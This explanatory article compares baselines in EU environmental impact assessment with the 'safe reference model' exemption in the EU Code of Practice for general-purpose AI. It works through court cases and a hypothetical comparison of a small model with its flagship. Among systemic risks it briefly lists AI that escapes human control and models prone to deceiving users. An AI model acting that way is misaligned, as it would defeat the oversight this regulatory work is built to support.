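# Baselines in EU environmental impact assessment and the safe reference model in the EU Code of Practice for AI

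## What do EU environmental assessment and EU AI rules require?

Public authorities in the European Union use environmental impact assessment (EIA) to find out how a large project, such as a motorway or a wind farm, would affect its surroundings before they decide whether to allow it. Directive 2011/92/EU, amended in 2014, sets out the steps, and each member state applies them through its own law. The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, gives developers of the most advanced AI models a way to show that they assess and control the large-scale dangers of those models, as the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires.

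Both use comparisons. An EIA report describes the present state of the environment and how it would change without the project. Under the Code, a company may skip some duties for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model. This second comparison raises a broader question. If AI models already on the market carry some danger, should the testing and protection required for a new model depend only on the danger it adds?

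### How a wind farm gets permission

For a company that wants to build a wind farm in Ireland, the first step is screening, which determines whether the project needs an EIA. According to *EIA screening*, a guide from the Sustainable Energy Authority of Ireland (SEAI), projects listed in Annex I of the Directive always need one, while projects in Annex II may need one depending on their potential impact. Wind farms are in Annex II. An EIA is probably required for thirty turbines on a bog but not for a single turbine behind a factory.

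The next step is scoping, in which the competent authority (the public body that will decide on the project) advises the developer on what the report must cover and in how much detail. In Luxembourg, the authority first consults other public bodies concerned with the project's environmental aspects, according to Guichet.lu's *Environmental impact assessment (EIA)*, a government guide. The European Commission (2009) considered scoping important mainly because it improves the quality of the assessment, and found that many member states had made it compulsory although the Directive did not require it.

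The developer then produces the EIA report, which SEAI's *What is an Environmental Impact Assessment?* describes as a report of the effects the project would have on the environment. For the wind farm, the report covers birds and bats, the peat under the access roads, noise at the nearest houses, and any archaeology on the hill. It also needs a baseline, because the project's effects can't be described without describing the environment it would change.

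In the consultation that follows, environmental authorities and the public comment on the project, as do other member states if its effects cross a border. The brochure *EIA Directive 35 years* describes public participation as a key feature of the procedure. Developers often find this part uncomfortable. For example, a local birdwatcher who has counted hen harriers on the hill for twenty years may know more about them than the consultants do.

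The authority now examines the report, the comments and any further information the developer had to supply. It reaches a reasoned conclusion on the project's significant effects and includes it in its decision to grant or refuse consent. It can attach conditions, such as stopping the turbines on nights when bats are active. The Directive regulates the procedure and leaves the outcome to the authority, so the authority may still approve a project that would cause serious harm, as long as it has examined that harm properly.

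The last step is monitoring, which is a fairly recent duty for projects. Ampatzis (2015), an official in the Commission's environment department, listed it as a step only for public plans and programmes, which fall under a separate directive, because the requirement for projects was new. Under the amended rules, the owner of a wind farm with significant harmful effects may have to count the birds its blades kill and report the numbers.

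### How a company assesses an AI model

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and serve as the basis for many products. Extra rules apply to the most advanced models because of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to their capabilities. Examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include cyber offence, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, AI that escapes human control, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

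Article 55 of the Act puts four duties on a company that provides such a model. The company must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave. It must assess and mitigate the systemic risks that could come from developing, marketing or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. It must also protect the model and the machines it is stored on from intruders.

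Article 55 does not specify how a company should do most of this, and the Code of Practice supplies a method. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool prepared by independent experts. Only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security (hereafter the Code), concerns Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code of Practice is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that signs it can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty than one that proves compliance by other means.

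Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence that a company has met its obligations. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, likewise describes codes of practice as having limited legal effect and granting no presumption of conformity, meaning that a company that follows one does not automatically count as compliant. The AI Office could therefore in principle find a signatory in breach of Article 55 even if the company had followed the Code in full.

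Under the Code of Practice published by the European Commission, a signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework that covers all its models. In it, the signatory sets and justifies its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then identifies the systemic risks of each new model. It must include four of the risks named above (all but threats to fundamental rights) and look for others.

Next the company analyses each risk. It gathers outside information, which can include a survey of what other models on the market can do. It tests the model, works out how the harm might happen, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. It may express the estimate as a word such as "moderate", a position in a grid of likelihood against impact, or ranges of percentages and euros.

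The company then decides whether to accept the risk. It normally does this using risk tiers, which it must define by measurable model capabilities. One tier might be the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. At least one tier must be above any the model has reached. The company must also leave a safety margin in case its tests did not bring out the model's full abilities or users get around its safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company may go ahead. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the steps.

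The company records all this in a Model Report, which it gives the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market. The report must contain a detailed justification for accepting the risks and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include the relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. A company that relies on a safe reference model must justify doing so in the report.

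### Who decides

In both procedures the party that wants to go ahead writes the report, and the main difference is who then judges it. A public authority reads the wind farm developer's report, hears from other people and grants or refuses consent, which the developer needs before it can build. The AI company decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable, and it does not need the AI Office's approval before the release. Outsiders also have a smaller role. There is no public consultation on a Model Report, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), signatories publish only high-level summaries, where these help to reduce risks, and none for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

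The Code is stricter than EU environmental assessment rules in one respect. A planning authority may approve a project that it knows to be harmful, whereas a signatory to the Code has promised not to release a model whose systemic risks it finds unacceptable. The strength of that promise depends on the criteria for acceptable risk, which the company writes itself. An official, and perhaps a neighbour who objects to the project, can challenge a poor choice of baseline in an EIA report before construction begins, but a poor choice of comparison in a Model Report may not be seen by anyone outside the company until the model is already on sale.

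The AI Office can then request information or access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, and have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough.

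### The law in December 2026

The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

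In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code of Practice, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Meta had announced its refusal in July 2025, when its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show its compliance in some other way. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

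Neither the Act's duties for these models nor the Code has changed so far. The amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes AI in certain regulated products. In the chapter on general-purpose models, it replaced only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. Articles 51 to 55 are unchanged. The AI Office has committed to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. Existing signatories would have to sign any new version. The July 2025 text was evidently still current in late October 2026, when the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of the Code's Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for risk.

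The EIA rules may change sooner. On 30 September 2026 the member states agreed a negotiating position on faster environmental assessments, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). The proposal would give developers single points of contact, more digital processes and clearer timelines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026). The European Parliament adopted its position in November by 367 votes to 268 (Votemap, *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*). The Council and Parliament still have to negotiate a final text.

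### Baseline, absolute risk and marginal risk

The cellar of a house by a river has a 10% chance of flooding in any given year. The neighbour plans to pave over a large garden, which will make rain run off it faster, and the town is digging a new drain. The drain alone would reduce the chance of a flood to 4%, but with the paving as well it would be 9%.

The absolute risk, once the neighbour has paved the garden, is 9 in 100. It is the total, with nothing subtracted. A baseline is whatever situation one chooses to compare with, and the marginal risk is the difference between the two:

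marginal risk = risk with the new thing − risk in the baseline

If the neighbour uses the cellar as it is today as the baseline, the marginal risk is 9 − 10, or minus one point, and the paving appears to do no harm. The owner of the house will prefer a counterfactual, which is a baseline that describes what would happen without the action. Without the paving the risk would be 4 in 100, so the marginal risk is 9 − 4, or five points, and the paving more than doubles the risk. Both sums are correct, but they use different baselines. In EIA terms, the cellar today belongs to the baseline scenario, and the cellar with a drain but no paving belongs to the future baseline.

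The two kinds of risk are also useful for different decisions. The owner needs the marginal risk to decide whether to object to the paving, and the absolute risk to decide whether to keep a piano in the cellar, because water from any source would damage the piano.

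## What must an environmental report say about the baseline?

The EIA rule on baselines is a single sentence, point 3 of Annex IV to the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2011). It requires a description of "the relevant aspects of the current state of the environment", which is the baseline scenario, and "an outline of the likely evolution thereof without implementation of the ...", which is the future baseline. The outline need only cover "natural changes" that the developer can assess with "reasonable effort" from the available information and scientific knowledge. This wording leaves the developer to judge, for example, which aspects are relevant and how much effort is reasonable.

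### The wording of Annex IV

The "relevant aspects" are those the project might affect. Point 4 of the annex lists the possible ones: population, human health, biodiversity, land, soil, water, air, climate, material assets, cultural heritage and landscape. For a wind farm on a bog, the report needs a long chapter on peat and hen harriers and a short one on air. Leaving out a topic is a serious mistake. If a report doesn't mention bats, for example, readers can't tell whether there are none on the site or nobody looked for them.

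Point 3 gives no date for the "current state". Ecologists may have surveyed the hill two years before the authority reads their results, and a fire or a hard winter in between can make the description wrong. But "current state" does refer to the environment that exists, rather than one that a permit or land-use plan would allow.

"Likely evolution" refers to the probable future without the project, so a developer should not choose the bleakest imaginable future to make the project look good. Annex IV requires only an outline of this future and sets no end date, even though the wind farm's first year and its twentieth may need quite different forecasts.

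The Directive does not define "natural changes", which is the hardest phrase to interpret. In a narrow sense, it covers only natural processes, such as heath growing into woodland or a river shifting its bed. A developer who read it that way would not have to predict cleaner cars, new houses or the closure of a nearby power station. In a wider sense, it covers anything that would happen in the ordinary course of events if nobody built the project.

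The wider sense fits the rest of the annex better. Point 5 requires a description of the effects "of the project", and an assessor can't isolate those without some idea of what else will affect the environment. The narrow sense would also exclude climate change from the forecast because people cause most of it, which is an odd result. Still, the word "natural" is in the text, and a developer could cite it to avoid forecasting traffic.

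Grammatically, "reasonable effort" limits only the forecast, not the description of the present, so a developer can't easily use it to justify a missing survey. A developer who can't forecast something also has to explain why, since point 6 requires the report to describe the forecasting methods, the difficulties and the main uncertainties.

### What changed in 2014

The first EIA directive, of 1985, and its 2011 successor required developers to describe the parts of the environment that the project was likely to affect significantly, but not how those parts would change without the project. The European Commission proposed a revision in October 2012, accompanied by its *Impact Assessment* (2012), and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2014. The revision put a somewhat longer list of environmental factors in point 4 and the baseline in a separate point.

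The amendment uses its new term, "baseline scenario", in two senses. In recital 31 of the preamble it means the likely future without the project, whereas in Annex IV it means the present state of the environment. Under the recital, the forecast is needed only "as appropriate", a qualification that point 3 of the annex does not contain. A preamble can help to interpret EU law but can't override it, so the annex prevails. Consultants can still use the term in either sense.

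Public plans and programmes, such as regional transport plans, had a similar rule much earlier. Annex I(b) of the European Union's *Directive 2001/42/EC* (2001) requires the report to describe the relevant aspects of the current state of the environment and how it is likely to change without the plan. It does not mention natural changes or reasonable effort, and it does not limit the forecast to an outline. Instead, under Article 5(2), the whole report need only include what may reasonably be required, given current knowledge, the methods available, and how detailed and how far advanced the plan is.

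The wording therefore gives an authority writing a transport plan no excuse for ignoring cleaner cars, but it may give one to a developer building a road in that plan. This may be because public authorities usually know more than private developers about what else will happen in a region. That would justify asking less of the developer, but not leaving out changes that the authority has already forecast. Under recital 32 of the 2014 amendment, developers should take account of the results of other assessments where these are relevant and available.

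### How assessors build a baseline

Work on the wind farm's baseline usually begins with a desk study. The *Guidelines for Preliminary Ecological Appraisal* (2018) from CIEEM, a professional body for ecologists, describe a rapid first assessment that combines this study with a walk over the site, partly to identify any further surveys the full assessment may need. For example, if old records mention bats and the ecologist finds a ruined barn with holes in the roof, someone will have to return at dusk in summer to survey for bats.

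The assessor also has to decide how much of the surrounding area to study. CIEEM uses the term "zone of influence" for the area a project may affect, and its size depends on the topic. For peat, it is the ground under the turbines and access roads and the land whose drainage they alter. For noise, it extends to the nearest houses, and for harriers, it includes wherever they hunt. A study area that is too small will miss some effects, and one that is too large can make them look trivial. If the project destroys four skylark nests, that is half of the eight on the hill but only 2 percent of the two hundred in the district.

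Baseline surveys take time because animals' activity changes with the seasons. According to vLex's *General approach and principles during screening and appropriate assessment*, a guidance text, establishing the baseline for a wind farm may take more than 12 months. Seabirds may need monthly surveys for 24 consecutive months, since weather and food supply strongly affect their numbers. Twelve months may be enough for species that stay in one area. The surveys should cover breeding, migration and hibernation where these are relevant. They are also useful after construction, because a count of dead harriers in the fifth year is hard to interpret without knowing how many harriers there were at the start.

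The assessor then forecasts how each topic will change. For some topics this means extending a trend, such as a slow decline in harriers, and asking whether its causes will continue. Others, such as traffic and air pollution, require a model. Climate change affects many of these forecasts, because a wind farm may stand for decades and a bog in a warmer climate may be drier whether or not anyone builds on it. Point 5(f) of Annex IV separately requires the developer to describe the project's effect on the climate and its vulnerability to climate change.

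A realistic forecast of the future baseline also includes other developers' approved projects, such as a second wind farm with permission on the next hill. But the assessor measures the project's effects against that baseline, so those effects exclude the harm the second wind farm will do. To prevent this, point 5(e) also requires the report to cover the project's combined effects with existing or approved projects.

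### A planned road

Suppose a planned road would pass a row of houses where the air now contains 38 micrograms of nitrogen dioxide per cubic metre (µg/m³). Vehicles are getting cleaner, so ten years after the road's planned opening, the figure would be 30 without the road and 33 with it.

Subtracting today's level of 38 from the 33 expected with the road gives minus 5, so the road appears to clean the air. If the future baseline of 30 is subtracted instead, the result is plus 3, and the road makes the air dirtier. Annex IV requires a report to describe both situations but does not specify which one to subtract. The best argument for the future baseline is again that point 5 concerns the effects of the project. Cleaner vehicles would arrive with or without the road, so the improvement they bring is not an effect of the road. A developer who relied on the narrow sense of "natural changes" could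 leave out the figure of 30, and readers would see only the improvement from 38 to 33.

The forecast may be wrong. If drivers keep their old diesels for longer than expected, the figure without the road might be 35. The figure with the road would also rise, to about 38, because the same diesels would use it. The road would still add 3, but the figure would no longer be lower than today's. The difference between two forecasts can therefore be more reliable than either forecast, as long as both contain the same error. A developer who adjusts only one forecast can make the harm look like an improvement. If the developer claims that traffic jams would keep the figure at 34 without the road, but leaves the forecast with the road at 33, the road appears to improve the figure by 1.

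The choice of year also matters. In the opening year, when more old vehicles are still in use, the figures might be 37 without the road and 41 with it, so the air would be worse than it is today and worse than it would be without the road. A report that covered only the tenth year would omit this, although point 5 requires short-term, medium-term and long-term effects to be covered. Point 5 also requires the developer to take account of EU and national environmental objectives, so the report must also compare the figure of 33 with the air quality standards, whichever baseline the developer prefers.

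### Missing surveys

In the English case *Regina v Cornwall County Council ex p Hardy* (2001), a planning committee had decided that a site needed further surveys for bats, but the council granted permission without waiting for them. The judge held that the committee could not conclude that there were no significant nature conservation issues until it had the results, and that the council could not put off the question until it approved the details of the scheme.

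The rule is less strict at the screening stage, when the authority is deciding only whether a project needs an EIA. The Estates Gazette reports an appeal over an industrial estate on land of possible importance for bats and golden plovers. The council had decided that no EIA was necessary before its planning committee knew the results of the bat and plover surveys, and the court dismissed the appeal.

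The High Court's judgment in *Buglife, R (on the application of) v Natural England* (2011) gives a fuller account of how a poor baseline comes about. National Grid's property company wanted to build a business park on 164 hectares of a former oil refinery in Kent, where 25 years of neglect had produced an excellent habitat for rare insects. A full survey of the invertebrates needed at least five visits between May and September, and preferably seven between April and October, all in the same year. The ground was full of asbestos, so the surveyors would have needed protective equipment.

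Medway Council then learned that it could get a government grant for the access road, but only if it gave the business park outline permission by April 2010. This left the developer about two months to prepare its report. An entomologist visited for one day in late August 2009, well after the best survey months of May and June, and sampled eleven parcels of land. Even so, the entomologist found 258 species, 13 of them in the Red Data Book of threatened species. The judge called the survey "wholly inadequate".

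Buglife, the charity that brought the case, nevertheless failed to get a full hearing. The judge interpreted the outline permission as the first stage of a longer assessment, and refused the application expressly because a new environmental statement would come before the approval of each later stage. If the August survey had been part of the only assessment, the report would clearly have broken the rules. The judge remarked that Buglife had "essentially" succeeded. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but the cause, a funding deadline that fell before the survey season, is unlikely to be unique to Kent.

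EU nature protection law is stricter about missing data than the EIA Directive. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2012 on a Greek plan to divert part of the upper Acheloos river to Thessaly. According to a presentation by Pyrgakis (2021), the court held that an authority can't consent to such a diversion without "reliable and updated data" on the birds if the project is likely to affect a protected bird area significantly. Authorities must be certain that a project will not harm the integrity of such a site. The EIA Directive does not require this certainty, so the ruling is only indirect evidence of what an ordinary EIA baseline needs. According to WWF Greece's *A river god…*, a campaign group's account, Greece's highest administrative court ruled against the diversion in 2014 and found breaches of several directives, including the EIA Directive.

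### What a permit allows and what a refinery emits

Two Californian rulings address the choice of baseline more directly. They apply the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which requires a similar report but does not bind European authorities. Under the state's guidelines, the baseline is normally the physical environment at the time the agency announces that it is preparing the report.

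The California Supreme Court's *Comm. for Better Environ. v. So. Coast Air Quality, etc* (2010) concerned a ConocoPhillips refinery in Los Angeles. The company wanted to make diesel with very little sulphur, which meant running its boilers and power plant harder. The local air quality agency estimated that this equipment would emit an extra 201 to 420 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day. The agency's threshold for a significant effect was 55 pounds, but it concluded that the project would have no significant effect and needed no full report, because each boiler would stay within the limits of its existing permit.

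The agency had in effect used the permitted maximum as its baseline. Under that baseline, the calculated increase would be zero even if the refinery ran all four boilers at full capacity at once. In ordinary operation, a boiler ran at its maximum only when another was shut down for maintenance, so the baseline did not reflect how the refinery actually operated. The court called such comparisons "illusory" and required the agency to compare the project with actual conditions and prepare a full report.

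ConocoPhillips objected that it had a legal right to run the boilers at the permitted level. The court replied that an accurate comparison would not take away the permits. Even if the company's rights prevented the agency from imposing a particular remedy, the agency would still have to describe the pollution. This seems right, since describing an effect is a different task from deciding what to do about it.

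The court let the agency choose how to measure actual conditions. It accepted that peak periods can matter as much as averages, but warned that companies might temporarily raise their output to establish a higher baseline. According to JD Supra's *Refinery EIR Upheld Against Challenge*, an appeal court in a later case between the same environmental group and agency accepted a baseline of near-peak emissions, at the 98th percentile, instead of the average the group wanted. A higher baseline makes the increase look smaller, so the method matters even when everyone agrees to use real data.

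The rule can also reward bad behaviour, because earlier damage can become part of the baseline for the next project. The California Supreme Court cited with approval two earlier decisions in which this happened. One used the actual condition of a quarry site as the baseline, although illegal mining had already damaged it. The other used the existing operations of an airport that had expanded for years without the required permit.

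### A railway compared with 2030

The California Supreme Court's *Neighbors etc. v. Exposition Metro Line* (2013) concerned a light-rail line from Culver City to Santa Monica. In its final environmental report, published in 2009, the authority building the line assessed how operating it would affect traffic and air quality by comparing conditions in 2030 with and without the line. It made no comparison with existing conditions. At one junction, the average morning delay in 2030 would be 34.2 seconds without the line and 49.0 seconds with it. The authority did not count this increase as significant, because the junction would move only from grade C to grade D on a scale from A to F.

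The court objected because the report left out the other baseline, not because it used this future one, which gave the more accurate answer for the planned road. The line would affect drivers for years before 2030, and the report did not describe conditions in those years. An agency free to choose any year could also pick one in which general congestion would hide the project's effect.

The court also had practical reasons for preferring existing conditions. People can measure them directly, while errors in a forecast build up over time. For example, traffic that grows by 1 percent a year is 22 percent heavier after twenty years, but at 2 percent it is 49 percent heavier. One outside group told the court that in a hypothetical future "the environment is what the statisticians say it is", whereas local people can check a description of today's streets against what they see.

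The court therefore held that an agency may use conditions in the distant future as its only baseline if it shows that a comparison with existing conditions would be misleading or uninformative. The air quality agency that had lost the refinery case gave an example. A factory emits 1,000 pounds of a pollutant a day, which existing regulations and newer vehicles will reduce to 500 by 2020. A new project there would emit 750 pounds a day, which is 250 less than today but 250, or 50%, more than the level expected in 2020. An agency may also adjust the existing baseline for a major change that it expects before the project starts, such as the completion of a tower already under construction next door.

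The rail authority had no evidence that a comparison with existing conditions would have misled anyone, so it had broken the rule. It could still build the line because the court found that the error had not deprived the public of substantial information. The judges split 3-3-1, according to Perkins Coie's *Use Of Future Baseline In CEQA Analysis Approved By California Supreme Court*. Justice Baxter's opinion would have allowed any realistic future baseline. Justice Liu, in *Neighbors for Smart Rail v. Exposition Metro Line Construction Authority*, supported the rule but was not confident that the error was harmless. His doubt is reasonable, since it is hard to know what a missing comparison would have shown.

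California's guidelines now contain both rules. The text on Casemine excludes from the baseline conditions that a permit would allow but that have never occurred. The *CEQA Guidelines Update* (2019) from Caltrans, the state's transport department, explains that an agency may use existing and future baselines together if reliable projections support the future one. An agency that did this for the planned road would report both the improvement of 5 and the harm of 3, and would have to explain to residents how both could be true.

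## When does the Code treat a new model as "similarly safe"?

Appendix 2 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets three conditions for the older model, which serves as the safe reference model, and three for the new one. A company applies these conditions to one systemic risk at a time, so a new model can be similarly safe for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation.

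### The safe reference model

An older model can qualify as the safe reference model if it reached the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. For a later model, the developer must have completed the Code's full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a Model Report. The AI Office's agreement is not required.

The company must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, safeguards, propensities (what the model tends to do, such as deceive users) and affordances (what its setting allows it to do, such as run code or search the web).

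Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. For example, if criminals have used the model in cyberattacks on hospitals, its developer would find it hard to keep using it as a reference for cyber offence, even if the original assessment was good.

### The comparison

The company starts with risk scenarios, which describe how a model could lead to harm. The new model can count as similarly safe only if, after the Code's ordinary risk identification, the company foresees no scenario for it that is materially different from those for the reference model. In one scenario for biological risk, a person with no laboratory training asks the model why a culture keeps dying. If the new model could also run laboratory equipment by itself, that would be a different scenario, and the model would fail the comparison even if it knew less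 biology.

The company then compares the two models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. These may be "light-weight", presumably meaning that they take little time and computing power to run, but must be at least state of the art. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard a minor increase in capabilities if it does not materially increase the systemic risk. This makes the test partly a matter of judgement, because the Code sets no numerical limit for a minor increase.

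There must also be no known difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher. A company can't fail this condition because of a difference it hasn't discovered, but it must still do its own testing, which prevents a serious loophole.

Some form of the word "material" appears in all three conditions, and the Code's glossary does not define it.

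Because measurements contain errors and the company may lack information about the reference, the company must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin". This is hard to reconcile with the allowance for error in the benchmark scores. Suppose the reference solves 140 of 200 hacking tasks and the new model solves 142. Luck could easily explain a difference of two tasks, so the company might call the scores equal. But luck could also hide a real advantage of ten tasks for the new model, which is the kind of error the safety margin is meant to cover. A cautious company would require the new model to score clearly below the reference, or run many more tasks before calling the scores equal.

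A reference model can lose its status later, for instance if someone finds a way around its safeguards. The company then has six months either to find another reference model that the new model matches or to apply the whole Code to the new model, including the parts of the assessment it skipped.

The six-month deadline covers only the skipped duties. If the discovery also means the new model's risks are unacceptable, the company must deal with them under the ordinary rules, by restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary. A serious incident involving the reference model can also be a reason to update the new model's report.

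### What the company may skip

The status affects four duties:

| Duty | What a company normally does | What changes for a similarly safe model |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Has qualified independent evaluators test the model | The company may skip this for the risk in question |
| Outside access after release | Gives independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards | The company may skip this for the risk in question |
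| Six-monthly updates | Sends the AI Office a new report on its most capable models at least every six months | The company may skip this if the model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
| Public summaries | Publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports where needed to assess or reduce risks | The company need not summarise the Model Report, or the Framework if all its models have the status |

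The loss of outside testing is probably the most important effect. A company that searches for a qualified evaluator without finding one is also excused from outside testing, but it must then treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code does not attach this condition to similarly safe models.

Outside evaluators with access to a model can find and publish problems that the company missed. The company normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, and it promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. These protections are of little use if the company doesn't have to give anyone access.

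The third relief spares a company a new full risk assessment, because the Code requires an updated report to contain the results of one. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by an organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might put the Code into practice. The November version matches this requirement: the company repeats its full risk assessment of its most capable models at least every six months, unless they are similarly safe or another exception applies.

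The exemption from six-monthly updates requires the model to be similarly safe for each identified risk. The exemption from public summaries requires only "a similarly safe or safer model" and doesn't specify which risks, although a model has that status only in relation to a particular risk. A company could try to withhold the summary of a model that passed on one risk and failed on three. The better reading is that the model must pass on all of them, since otherwise the public would lose information about risks that nobody has shown to be similar.

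### What stays in place

The company must still identify and analyse the new model's risks as it would for any other model. It must run its own state-of-the-art evaluations with qualified staff. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for these evaluations in most cases. The company must have adequate safeguards, and must protect the model from theft unless a separate exemption for models weaker than an open-weight model applies.

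The company must also give the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the comparison and explains why no outside evaluator took part. After release, the company must monitor the model, update the report if something undermines its conclusions, and report serious incidents. For example, if the model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must report this within two days of learning of it.

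*The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) describes a larger reduction in work. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus and two smaller models, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller models, it will have "very few specific things to do" for them.

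That is more generous than the list of reliefs, under which the company must still do its internal work. But much of the work on Opus would be useful for the other two. The Code also allows one Model Report for several models if the assessment of one can't be understood without the others.

Similarly safe status reduces the scrutiny a new model receives, but the company must still decide whether the model's risk is acceptable. If the reference model's cyber offence risk is just below the company's limit, a minor increase could take the new model over it. A model can also be similarly safe for cyber offence but pose an unacceptable risk of manipulation.

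### A smaller version of a flagship

Suppose a company released a flagship model in January 2026 after a full assessment with outside evaluators. In June it wants to release a smaller, cheaper version.

The company first has to work out whether the smaller version is a new model. Under Commission guidelines that METR quotes, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the long first stage of training. Anything the provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. So if the company made the smaller version by modifying the flagship, it would update the existing report.

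The model must also be large enough for these rules to apply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold for systemic risk at more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations) in training.

Suppose, then, that the small model had its own pre-training run above the threshold, and that customers can use both models only through the company's servers. The flagship has a Model Report, its developer knows everything about it that there is to know, and nothing has cast doubt on its safety since January. It qualifies as a reference. The results of the comparison, with invented scores, might look like this:

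| Systemic risk | Flagship's score | Small model's score | Other differences | Similarly safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 62% | 48% | No filter for dangerous biology questions | Not without the filter |
| Loss of control | 55% | 40% | None known | Yes |
| Cyber offence | 70% | 71% | None known | Arguable |
| Harmful manipulation | 58% | 57% | One-tenth of the price | Probably not |

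The small model knows less biology, but it lacks the filter that blocks dangerous questions to the flagship. Without that filter, it could be more dangerous than the flagship, so the company has to restore it before claiming that the small model is similarly safe. Loss of control is an easy case because the small model scores much lower and has no known differences that would increase the risk.

The small model scored one point higher on cyber offence. The company could attribute this to chance or call it a minor increase, but it would have to explain how it allowed for a safety margin. More tests might settle the matter and would take less effort than arguing with the AI Office.

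A smaller model isn't always safer when the risk is manipulation. The two models are about equally persuasive, but the smaller one lets a propagandist hold ten conversations for the price of one. The Code lists scalability and the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk. If the lower price makes a mass campaign plausible that was too expensive before, the risk scenario is materially different and the new model doesn't qualify as similarly safe.

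The company would therefore need outside evaluators for manipulation, and perhaps for cyber offence, but not for the other two risks. On the better reading of the publication rule, it would still have to publish a summary where one is needed. The exemption from six-monthly updates would make no difference, because only the company's most capable models need them and the small model isn't one of them.

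If the company later let people download the small model, users could remove the filter, and the comparison for biological risk would probably fail.

The company also has to choose which versions to compare. A model can have many versions, with different tools and safeguards, and under the Code's glossary, "model" in a comparison means a single version. Comparing the small model's best-protected version with a flagship version that has powerful tools and few safeguards would make the small model look safer than it is. The condition on known differences would not prevent this, because every difference would be in the small model's favour. The AI Office should therefore check which version of the reference model the company used.

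### Models from before July 2025

The Code allows older models as references even if nobody assessed them under its rules, because in July 2025 no model had been through its process. Otherwise, the first companies to use the Code would have had nothing to compare their models with.

Many older models could qualify, however. CSET names GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of models with systemic risk, and all four were on the market before the Code. Their developers could use any of them as a reference unless there were reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. If nobody tested a model properly, the absence of such grounds is weak evidence that its risks are acceptable, because nobody would have found any problems it had.

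Companies tested their models unevenly before July 2025. According to Campos, they chose which risks to cover, so some might leave out persuasion. Campos knew of no developer that covered all the usual risks, except perhaps Google DeepMind. The reference model for harmful manipulation could therefore be one that its developer never tested for manipulation. The new model's benchmark scores would have to be no higher than the reference model's, but the company could run those benchmarks on both models now, without ever fully assessing the reference model.

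This is less of a problem in late 2026 than it was at first. A new flagship will usually be much more capable than any model from before July 2025, so it can't pass the benchmark condition against one of those. Smaller models might still pass. Companies have until August 2027 to bring their older models into line with the AI Act, but Appendix 2 does not require this of a reference model and sets no date after which old models stop qualifying.

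The drafters could have limited the exception to one or two years, or required the company to assess an old reference model for the risk in question before relying on it. The company would have had to do that assessment only once, and could then have used it for every later comparison with that model.

### A company's own models and those of its rivals

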